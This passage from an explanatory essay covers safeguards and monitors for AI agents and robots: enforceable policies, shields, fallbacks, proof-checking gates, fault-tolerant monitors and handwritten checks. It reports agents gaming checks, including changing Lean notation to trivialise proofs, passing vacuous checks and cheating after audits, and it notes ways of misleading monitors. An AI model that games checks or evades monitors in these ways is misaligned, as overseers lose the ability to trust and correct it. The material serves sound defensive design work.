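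Withholding also fails when an action needs a response from the outside world. A monitor can't hold back an e-mail until it sees how the program handles the reply, because no reply will come until the e-mail is sent. Agents that deal with other agents or with physical objects take many actions of this kind. The monitor must decide on these immediately, so it can enforce only safety properties.

### Events that a mechanism can only observe

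Schneider's clock is one example of an event that no mechanism can stop. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), build this into the theory. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the mechanism can prevent by terminating the system, and those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
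- After a request, delivery must follow within three time units.

The login rule is enforceable because the mechanism can observe the failure and the passage of time, though it can't prevent either, and can block logins until the waiting period ends. The delivery rule isn't enforceable, because when three time units have passed without a delivery, the rule is still unbroken and there are no grounds to intervene. The next clock tick breaks the rule, and the mechanism can't prevent that tick.

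Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when it meets three conditions. Every violation must become irreparable at an action the monitor can block. A program must be able to decide whether a finite run can still lead to a valid one. The policy must also allow the run in which nothing has happened yet. If a policy is written as a finite automaton, a program can check whether it is enforceable, although the check can take a lot of computation.

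Whether an action is controllable depends on where the mechanism is. A computer system that assigns roles to users can refuse to assign one, while a subsystem can only observe the new role and adjust what it permits. Similarly, a gate on agent 2 can control agent 2's moves, while a gate on agent 1 can only observe them.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) applies this theory to safeguards for AI systems. A safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls, and it can base its decisions only on what it observes. The resulting guarantee covers which actions the system may take, but not the state of the world, which can become dangerous through events outside the system's control.

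### Where to put the gate in the two-agent game

In the two-agent game, only the pair (1,1) is unsafe. If agent 2 has promised to choose 0 but tries to choose 1, the outcome depends on which agent the gate controls and who moves first.

| Mechanism | Pairs that can still occur |
|---|---|
| gate on agent 2 that turns every 1 into 0 | (0,0), (1,0) |
| gate on agent 1, which moves after agent 2 | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |
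| gate on agent 1, which moves before or together with agent 2 | (0,0), (0,1) |
| alarm after both have moved | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), **(1,1)** |

A gate on agent 2 enforces the promise whatever agent 2 attempts, so agent 1 can rely on it. An alarm that sounds after both agents have moved can't prevent (1,1) in that round, though it may help in the next.

A gate on agent 1 works best if agent 1 moves last. The gate can then observe agent 2's choice and block agent 1 from choosing 1 only when agent 2 has chosen 1, so all three safe pairs remain available. If agent 2 moves last, its move can complete the unsafe pair, and the gate can't stop it. The gate must then hold agent 1 to 0 every time, which is safe but not transparent, because it also blocks the safe pair (1,0).

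### Shields and fallbacks

For an agent that acts step by step, a shield serves as the gate. In every state of the safe region, it permits only actions that keep the system inside that region, whatever the environment does.

If one decision-maker controls the whole system, there is a single best shield. Brorholt and colleagues construct it by permitting every action that at least one safe shield permits. The result is still safe because each of these actions leads to a state from which the system can stay safe. The combined shield therefore blocks an action only if it could make a later violation unavoidable.

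Agents with separate masks have no such best solution. In the two-agent game, it is safe to leave agent 1 free and hold agent 2 to 0, or to do the reverse. Combining the two sets of masks is unsafe because both agents could then choose 1, so someone has to decide which agent gets the freedom. Adalat and colleagues describe an earlier method by Melcer and colleagues that starts from one safe joint action and gradually enlarges the agents' masks, as long as every combination of allowed actions stays safe. Starting from (0,0), the method would give the extra action to whichever agent it considered first.

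Shields need a model of the system that is small enough to compute with. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, can work with less. A complex controller that nobody has proved safe does the normal work, and a simpler, verified controller serves as the fallback. The monitor hands control to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe, and it can return control later.

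These states may form only part of the safe region, because the fallback is one way of staying safe among others. A robot whose fallback can only brake has to hand over control earlier than one whose fallback can also swerve.

Brorholt and colleagues describe a related method, model-predictive shielding, in which a program simulates the normal controller's chosen action before each step. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from the resulting state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The method assumes a deterministic environment because the simulation covers only one outcome. Zhang and colleagues describe a version for several agents, in which a central program looks for a small group of agents whose switch to the fallback is enough to keep the system safe, so the others can carry on. The central search makes this version hard to use with large teams.

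Terminating a program is also a fallback. It works well for a refund agent because no more refunds go out, but a moving robot keeps rolling after its control program ends. The robot's fallback has to be an action such as braking, so its monitor must be able to insert actions as well as block them.

### The timing condition, with two robots

A fallback prevents harm only if it takes effect in time. The condition is

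detection time + response time < time until the system leaves the safe region.

The deadline is the moment when the system leaves the safe region, which may be well before the harm occurs. A car can still be 30 metres from a wall when braking can no longer prevent a crash. The response time ends when the fallback takes effect, though the fallback may need more time after that to bring the system to rest.

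For a tool call, the condition is usually easy to meet, because the call can wait while the monitor checks it. Robots keep moving during the check. Suppose two of them approach head-on in a narrow aisle, each at 2 m/s. A robot takes 0.3 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². It covers

2 × 0.3 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres

before it stops. The two robots together need 3.2 metres, so both stop safely if they start to react when they are more than 3.2 metres apart.

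The timing condition gives the same answer. Once both robots are braking, they need 2 metres in total to stop, so at full speed the safe region is every gap above 2 metres. The gap shrinks by 4 metres per second, so robots that start d metres apart leave the safe region after (d − 2)/4 seconds. This is longer than 0.3 seconds only if d is more than 3.2.

Every further 0.1 s of delay adds 0.4 metres to the gap at which braking must start. If the monitor checks the gap ten times a second, the gap may fall below the limit just after a check and go unnoticed for almost 0.1 s, so the monitor has to trigger braking at 3.6 metres. In a system of n components, Bauer and Falcone's decentralised monitors can report up to n steps late. With two robots and ten steps a second, that could add another 0.8 metres.

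Suppose that one robot never brakes. If the other begins to react at a gap of 3.2 metres, they collide after about 0.9 seconds, while the braking robot is still moving at 0.8 m/s. If the gap is long enough, the braking robot stops first, but the other then runs into it at 2 m/s. No initial gap is large enough to prevent contact, though stopping reduces the impact, since the robots would otherwise meet at 4 m/s.

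The compliant robot's monitor can observe the deviating robot but not control it. Brorholt and colleagues' platoon has the same problem, because a car can't prevent the car behind from hitting it. To prevent the collision, either enforcement must act on the deviating robot or the compliant robot must be able to move out of its way. The table gives the gap each option needs, assuming that the robots are 0.6 metres wide and that the compliant one can accelerate at 2 m/s² backwards or sideways.

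| Response | Gap needed | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| compliant robot brakes, the other never does | no gap is enough | |
| compliant robot brakes on time, and an override brakes the other 0.5 s late | 4.2 m | control of the other robot's brakes |
| compliant robot moves sideways by its own width | 4.3 m | free space beside it |
| compliant robot brakes, then reverses at 2 m/s | 5.2 m | free space behind it for as long as the other keeps coming |

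The figures for moving sideways and reversing are for a compliant robot that starts to evade at once. If it first has to detect that the other robot isn't braking, it may need a longer gap. Moving sideways also fails if the other robot swerves the same way.

The safe region therefore depends on which agents may deviate. It includes every gap above 2 metres if both robots are sure to brake, but no gap at all if one may never brake and there is no way out of the aisle. A designer who computes the region assuming that every agent complies can't use it to decide when to respond to one that doesn't.

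Engineers can give a monitor a way to intervene in advance, for instance by fitting the other robot with brakes that engage whenever a regular release signal stops. If that robot deviates, the compliant robot's monitor could then halt it by interrupting the signal, even if the deviating robot's software no longer responds.

### What intervention costs

Early intervention makes the timing condition easier to meet, but it also interrupts more runs that would have ended well. In Brorholt and colleagues' platoon of ten cars, the best results correspond to an average gap of about 29 metres with shields and 19 metres without. Part of the extra distance was needed for safety, since the unshielded cars risked crashing.

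When a monitor can block tool calls, the amount of permitted work the agent loses depends mostly on how often the monitor is wrong. In Xiao and colleagues' live test, the agent lost hardly any permitted tasks when ContrAgent did the blocking, but lost most of them when a second language model did the checking.

A wrong intervention can also be dangerous. In some simulations, the revised TCAS logic caused near-collisions by reversing orders that both pilots were obeying.

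The overhead of observation depends on how often the mechanism has to check something. Schneider points out that checking a program before every machine instruction could add very high overhead. Checking only when the program requests something from the operating system, such as access to a file, adds much less because the processor interrupts the program at that point anyway. The mechanism can also skip events that wouldn't change its own state. For the rule "send no messages after reading a file", for example, it can ignore everything except file reads and messages.

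### Sanctions, exclusion and repair

If a mechanism can't prevent a violation, an institution can still respond afterwards. Modgil, Oren and colleagues, in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, contrast two ways to regulate agents. Regimentation makes violations impossible, as a gate does. The alternative leaves agents free to break the rules but imposes a loss on those that do. (They call this alternative "enforcement", whereas the security researchers above use the word for blocking.)

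Sanctions protect others only through deterrence. An agent that weighs costs and benefits will comply if

probability of a sanction × size of the sanction > gain from the violation.

If an agent gains 100 dollars from a violation and the institution catches one violation in four, the fine must exceed 400 dollars to deter it. An agent that is faulty or misread its instructions doesn't make this calculation. AI agents may also respond only weakly to correction. In Vaid's experiments, most agents still cheated after reading that an audit had reversed a decision to accept a teammate's cheat.

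Sanctions also need evidence that both sides accept. In an example from Modgil and colleagues, a customer's finance department must pay a supplier within seven days. If the supplier's report decides whether the money arrived, the supplier can deny receiving it and have the department wrongly punished. If a message from the department counts as proof, the department can send the message without paying. They therefore require the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as payment, such as money in the supplier's account, and on a trusted observer to report it. They also recommend warning agents in danger of breaking a rule. A reminder on the sixth day could prevent a violation while leaving the decision to the agent.

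Exclusion works better than a fine against a faulty agent because it doesn't depend on the agent's motives. But it prevents only later violations, so every agent can commit one before being excluded. If an excluded agent can return under a new name, it can commit another. Ethereum reduces this problem by requiring a deposit before each new identity can vote.

Repair suits harms that somebody can undo. A company can reverse a mistaken refund, and Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's recovery procedure for shared ledgers cancels some transactions after an attack. Nobody can undo a collision, so the robots need prevention.

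Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that the response should also depend on why an agent broke the rule. They define disobedience as intentional violation and distinguish four kinds.

| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| direct disobedience | a driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | sanction, and a review of the monitoring |
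| justified exception | the taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | record of the breach, with a reduced sanction or none |
| civil disobedience | activists openly post images that a platform bans as explicit, to get the ban on them lifted | sanction, and a record for those who review the rule |
| trolling | a car always speeds because its owner wants to show off | sanction, and no say in reforming the rule |

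Unintentional violations with a valid excuse usually get a milder response, along with better information about the rules.

The proposed system first checks whether an agent broke a rule, then classifies the violation and chooses a response. A reason counts as a justification only if it is relevant, fits the agent's account of events and doesn't conflict with reliable evidence. A violation that fits no other category counts as direct disobedience. If the institution waives a sanction, the violation stays on record so that the waiver doesn't implicitly change the rule.

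The proposal is conceptual, and Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested it. It relies heavily on the reasons agents give, so an agent that invents a plausible emergency may escape punishment. It also assumes that the institution makes no mistakes, and leaves appeals to future work.

Slavkovik and colleagues also object to making all violations impossible. In one of their examples, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to go forward because the pedestrian light is green, but the robot moves back because a car is about to run the red light. A gate that enforced "always obey the user" would have sent the person into the road. A gate could instead enforce "obey unless the way is unsafe", but Slavkovik and colleagues argue in effect that designers can list every exception only in small, controlled environments.

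Gates are therefore better suited to narrow rules against irreversible harm, and sanctions to broad rules whose exceptions are hard to foresee. A warehouse could use a gate to make its robots brake before they collide, and fines to make their owners respect the speed limit.

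## What must be true of the monitor itself?

In the two-agent game, a gate that turns every 1 from agent 2 into a 0 prevents the unsafe pair (1,1) however agent 2 behaves. Agent 1 then has to trust the gate instead of agent 2. If agent 2 can make its move without going through the gate, rewrite the gate's program, or find an input that the program handles wrongly, (1,1) becomes possible again.

### The reference monitor

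Security engineers have had a name for a trustworthy gate since 1972, when a planning study for the US Air Force described the "reference monitor". This mechanism decides which users and programs may perform which operations on protected objects, such as files. It has to meet these requirements:

- It checks every relevant operation, and nothing can bypass it (complete mediation).
- The users and programs it controls can't tamper with it.
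- It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

The last requirement limits what a gate can judge, because a program that determines on its own whether any proposed payment, message or booking is acceptable soon becomes too complicated to check.

### A gate that checks proofs

In Proof-Carrying Contracts, Ciliberto and colleagues keep the gate, which they call the Airlock, small by requiring the agent to attach a proof to every tool call. The agent may need a long search to find the proof, but the Airlock only has to check each step against fixed logical rules. Both parties can verify which software the Airlock is running before they sign the contract, so it doesn't matter whose computer it runs on.

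In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. These clauses must hold at every moment:

- Spending commitments, including fees, are at most 2,000 euros.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from a language model with a prompt that both sides agreed on. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. It pays the fee once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. The Airlock refunds the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

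To state what the agent must prove, let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the clauses. Each tool has a model that lists every state s′ a call might pass through when it starts in s, including failed and half-finished ones. The agent sees only part of the state. For every state s that satisfies C and matches what the agent sees, it must prove that

1. the model lists at least one state s′, and
2. every s′ that the model lists satisfies C.

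Without the first condition, the agent could get approval for a call that the model doesn't cover, because the second condition would be trivially true with no cases to check. The proof must also allow for changes that may happen while the agent prepares it.

The Airlock blocks a call that would send the passport to a stranger because the model of that call includes a state in which the stranger has received it. That state breaks a clause, so the statement is false and has no correct proof. When the agency's partner hotel gets a rating of 5, asking the same question again doesn't change the rating, because it returns the recorded answer.

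This gate can allow more than a fixed rule would. A cap of 600 euros a night would keep the family within budget, but it would reject a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, even though the total of 1,900 is also within budget. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, for given tool models and a given view of the state, no safe rule can allow a call whose required statement is false. In practice, though, the gate allows a call only if the agent also finds a proof of that statement.

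### Why the guarantee holds for a hostile agent

Their first theorem states that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The proof is by induction over the Airlock's operations:

1. A control routine, which belongs to the Airlock, starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses.
2. Suppose the clauses hold when an operation begins. If the operation is a run of the control routine, they continue to hold, because the designers proved this in advance.
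3. **If the operation is a tool call, the checker has accepted a proof that every state in the model satisfies the clauses.** The model includes every state that can really occur, so the clauses hold throughout the call.
4. Each operation begins where the last one ended, so the clauses also hold when the next one begins.

Adalat and colleagues' proof for masks has a similar structure, but it depends on every agent taking an action from its mask. The proof here relies on the checker's verdict instead. If a hostile agent submits false proofs or none, the Airlock doesn't run the agent's calls.

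The second theorem covers the possible outcomes of a standard contract. The contract may never start because its conditions aren't met. If it settles, the goal held when settlement began. If it terminates, the control routine had found a reason, such as an approaching deadline. Two further theorems extend the guarantee from the Airlock's records to the real world and to every possible agent. None of these theorems guarantees that the family gets its trip, since an agent that does nothing breaks no clause.

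Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the framework in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and Lean has checked their proofs. The Airlock also uses Lean's kernel, a small core program, to check the agent's proofs. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, but programmers have written several kernels independently, and disagreements between them expose bugs (Lean, 2026). If the Airlock requires several kernels to accept each proof, only one of them needs to be sound.

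Extra kernels don't help if they all check the wrong statement. In one Lean submission system, AI agents changed the notation so that a difficult-looking statement became trivial to prove. The Airlock therefore has to build each statement itself, from definitions that the agent can't alter.

### What the proof still assumes

The full guarantee depends on these seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail in the travel contract |
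|---|---|---|
| sound checking | the checker accepts only proofs of true statements | a bug lets the agent book an unrated hotel |
| coverage | the tool models include every state that can occur | a booking incurs a fee that the model leaves out |
| start and control | the control routine starts the contract safely and keeps it safe between calls | the refund begins too late to meet the deadline |
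| execution integrity | the Airlock runs exactly the call that the proof was about | the recipient of the passport changes after the check |
| fidelity | the records stay true of the world | a hotel cancels a room that the record lists as held |
| adequacy | true records that satisfy the clauses imply the protection people wanted | the three hotels are in three different countries |
| isolation | the agent can act only through the Airlock | the agent has its own internet connection |

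Fidelity and adequacy connect compliance with safety in the world. For the budget, the Airlock keeps a ledger and reserves an amount for each payment before it sends the instruction, because the provider could charge the account before any reply arrives. For every payment, the following should then hold:

amount charged ≤ limit given to the provider ≤ amount reserved in the ledger.

Adding up all payments shows that the total charged is at most the total reserved, which the clause keeps at or below 2,000 euros. The Airlock can ensure that reservations stay within 2,000 euros. Whether charges stay within reservations depends on the payment provider respecting its limits, which no proof about the Airlock can establish.

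Whether the contract is adequate depends on its wording. The clauses above don't require the hotels to be near one another, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still arrange a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that other AI agents could search for such outcomes before the parties sign. The hotel ratings are also a weak point, because a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the model.

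The theorem for every possible agent assumes isolation, but safety doesn't strictly require it. An agent may keep some direct access to the outside if the tool models cover everything it could do with that access, and if none of those actions can break a clause or make the records false. Broad access doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose the agent could spend 5,000 euros through another account at any time. The tool models are false if they leave this out, but if they include it, every call might break the budget, so the agent can't prove that any call is safe. The records are also false if the spending never appears in them. It is therefore simpler to run the agent in a sandbox, without passwords or a network connection of its own.

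Even a sandboxed agent may leak information if its language model runs on another company's servers, because that company receives whatever the agent sends to the model. Sandboxes can also fail. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a misconfiguration had broken the isolation assumed in some of its cybersecurity tests.

Ciliberto and colleagues have not tested whether agents can find the proofs in time or whether people can write contracts that match their intentions, and they leave both questions to future work. Without these tests, it is hard to know how much useful work an agent could do under this system.

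### Combining tools is easier than combining agents

The framework offers a way to reuse proofs. A "capability module" packages a set of tools with their models and a description of what may change while none of the tools is running. For example, one module could handle payments and another bookings. If running either module changes the other only in ways the other's description allows, the separate proofs of coverage and fidelity also hold for the combination. A shop may charge an earlier payment during a booking if the payment module's description allows it.

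This is assume-guarantee reasoning applied to tools. Designers don't have to prove coverage and fidelity again for every combination, but each contract still needs its own arguments for adequacy and for the control routine. For example, two payment modules might each stay within their own limit but together exceed the family's budget.

The theorems cover one agent under one contract, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave agents that share resources to a second paper. For example, two agents, each behind its own Airlock, might draw on one budget of 2,000 euros. Agent 1's Airlock must then include agent 2's payments in its models as changes from outside. If agent 2 may spend any amount, agent 1 can't prove that any payment is safe, but if agent 2's contract limits it to 800 euros, agent 1 can commit up to 1,200. Agent 1's safety then depends on agent 2's contract again, although an Airlock now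 enforces that contract.

### When reports don't arrive

A single gate can make an agent wait for the gate's decision, but a monitor that collects reports from several agents may never receive some of those reports.

Suppose a monitor of the two-agent game learns that agent 1 chose 1 but receives nothing from agent 2. Agent 2 may have done nothing, or it may also have chosen 1 and an attacker blocked the report. The monitor has the same information in both cases, so if it must answer "safe" or "violation" by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of them. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any violation that a monitor can establish only by combining events from at least two agents. If an attacker can suppress reports, no monitor can guarantee all three of a correct answer, a definite answer and an answer by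 the deadline.

The monitor therefore needs to be able to return the verdict "unknown", which means that its record of past events may be incomplete. The verdict "undecided" in Bauer and colleagues' monitors is different. It means that future events could still either satisfy or violate the property.

To give an all-clear, the monitor has to establish that its evidence is complete. If agents number their events, the monitor can detect that event 6 is missing when event 7 arrives without it. A missing last event leaves no such gap, so each agent also regularly reports the highest number it has used. If an agent sends nothing at all, the monitor can mark it as unavailable after a timeout, but can be sure that something is wrong only if message delays have a known limit. One short message per agent in each period is enough for this bookkeeping, however many events there are, and a sound all-clear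 is impossible with fewer.

Kekatos and colleagues tested their protocol on the monitors of a robot swarm whose plans came from a language model. Under a series of faults, the protocol never reported compliance when missing evidence would have shown a violation. A simpler coordinator, which used whatever evidence arrived, made that error three times. The core results assume that agents report their own events honestly.

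### Monitors that crash

Using several monitors avoids dependence on one, but they can fail too. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014), in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, consider monitors that each observe part of a system and share their observations through a common memory. Any of them may crash, so they must not wait for one another. Each eventually gives an opinion, and the opinions together must distinguish legal situations from illegal ones.

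One of their examples requires servers to acknowledge every request and never to acknowledge a request that nobody sent. The verdict can change each time another monitor's observations come in:

| Monitors included | New observation | Situation so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | request A | illegal |
| 1 and 2 | acknowledgement of A | legal |
| 1 to 3 | request B | illegal |
| 1 to 4 | acknowledgement of B | legal |

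The property's alternation number is the length of the longest such alternating sequence, which is 4 here. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that for every k up to the number of monitors, some property with alternation number k needs at least k different opinions. Any property with alternation number k needs at most k + 1. Some properties therefore need more opinions than "true" and "false", however the designer combines the monitors' answers.

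Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues extend this result to temporal formulas in *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*. They start from a logic with four verdicts: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. These are enough for one central monitor to check that a request and its acknowledgement come in the right order, but not for two unreliable monitors to check two such pairs at once. They therefore add verdicts that express different degrees of certainty. For a formula with alternation number k, 2⌈k/2⌉ + 4 verdicts are enough, which is eight if k is 4.

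Monitors also generally can't detect the real-time order of events if there is no limit on delays (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025). If one monitor observes approvals and another observes refunds, they may need reliable timestamps to check that the approval came first.

### Monitors that lie

A faulty monitor may crash and stop reporting, or it may invent events, hide them or give a false verdict. Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026), in *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, work out how much redundancy is needed for an outside client to rely on the verdict when up to t monitors are faulty.

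| Type of fault | Monitors that must observe each event | Matching verdicts the client needs |
|---|---|---|
| faulty monitors crash | t + 1 | 1 |
| faulty monitors may lie | 2t + 1 | t + 1 |

If up to t monitors may fail, but only by crashing, t + 1 observers per event ensure that at least one survives to report it. If faulty monitors may also send false reports, t of them could report the same invented event, so the others should accept a report only if t + 1 monitors make it. A real event then needs 2t + 1 observers, because t of them may fail to report it and t + 1 reports must remain. The client needs t + 1 matching verdicts, since t faulty monitors could all give the same false one.

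If one observer might lie, each event needs three observers. With only two, if one reports the event and the other denies it, nobody can tell which one is lying.

These requirements apply to properties that any unobserved event might violate. A monitor can report a violation of such a property as soon as it observes one, but it needs the complete record to confirm that none occurred.

Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate the danger of incomplete records with Chainlink, a network that supplies prices and other outside data to programs on blockchains. A rotating leader chooses which observations go into each report. They cite a security analysis in which a dishonest leader could shift the reported price of the cryptocurrency Ether by up to 8.47 percent without leaving a trace.

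Like the thresholds for agents, these numbers help only if the designer has good reason to expect at most t faults. If the monitors use the same language model, one planted message might mislead them all.

### Checks written as ordinary code

Most agent systems rely on handwritten checks, such as a test suite or a script that looks for required parts of a document, rather than on checking formal proofs. In *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), an agent works on a task until such a check accepts the result or the budget runs out. The agent can't modify the check, and its own claim to have finished doesn't count. The system provably never marks a task as done without a verdict from the check, but it can still mark a bad result as done if the check wrongly accepts it.

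Bhardwaj and colleagues examined 57 of these loops from their own catalogue, all of which had passed review and been released. They found 47 checks with a defect called vacuity, where a check passes when the thing it should examine is missing. An agent could satisfy such a check by deleting its work. One check meant to catch invented legal citations searched only for citations in the formats used by its list of real cases, so it never examined invented citations that named an unknown series of law reports.

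They call another defect self-attestation, where the check applies a strict test to a value supplied by the agent or component it is examining. For example, one record of which check had run took its value from the check itself. Requiring the work to exist fixes vacuity, but fixing self-attestation requires a value from a source that the examined party can't control.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measure how often a check wrongly accepts bad work by damaging correct work in known ways. The programs that do the damage have no access to the checks, so the damage can't be skewed towards defects that the checks already catch. The repaired checks accepted none of 209 damaged versions, which suggests an error rate of at most 1.8 percent. But the researchers had used the same set of damaged versions to guide the repairs. When they tested the same checks on new kinds of damage, the checks wrongly accepted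 23.3 percent.

Repeated attempts make such errors more serious. If an agent submits five bad results and each has an independent 23.3 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.767⁵ ≈ 73 percent.

Even if the monitor's error rate is 1.8 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one error over the series is almost 9 percent. An agent that learns from each rejection could get past the monitor more often than this. A designer who allows retries should therefore measure the error rate over the whole series of attempts.

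A language model can act as an additional judge where no simple check exists. If the system accepts work only when both the ordinary check and the model approve, adding the model can't increase the number of wrong acceptances, because an attacker who persuades the model must still get past the ordinary check. This protection disappears if the model can approve work by itself. The model may also reject good work.

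A measured error rate applies only to the check and the kinds of errors that were tested, so designers need to measure it again when they change the agent. This matters more as agents improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.
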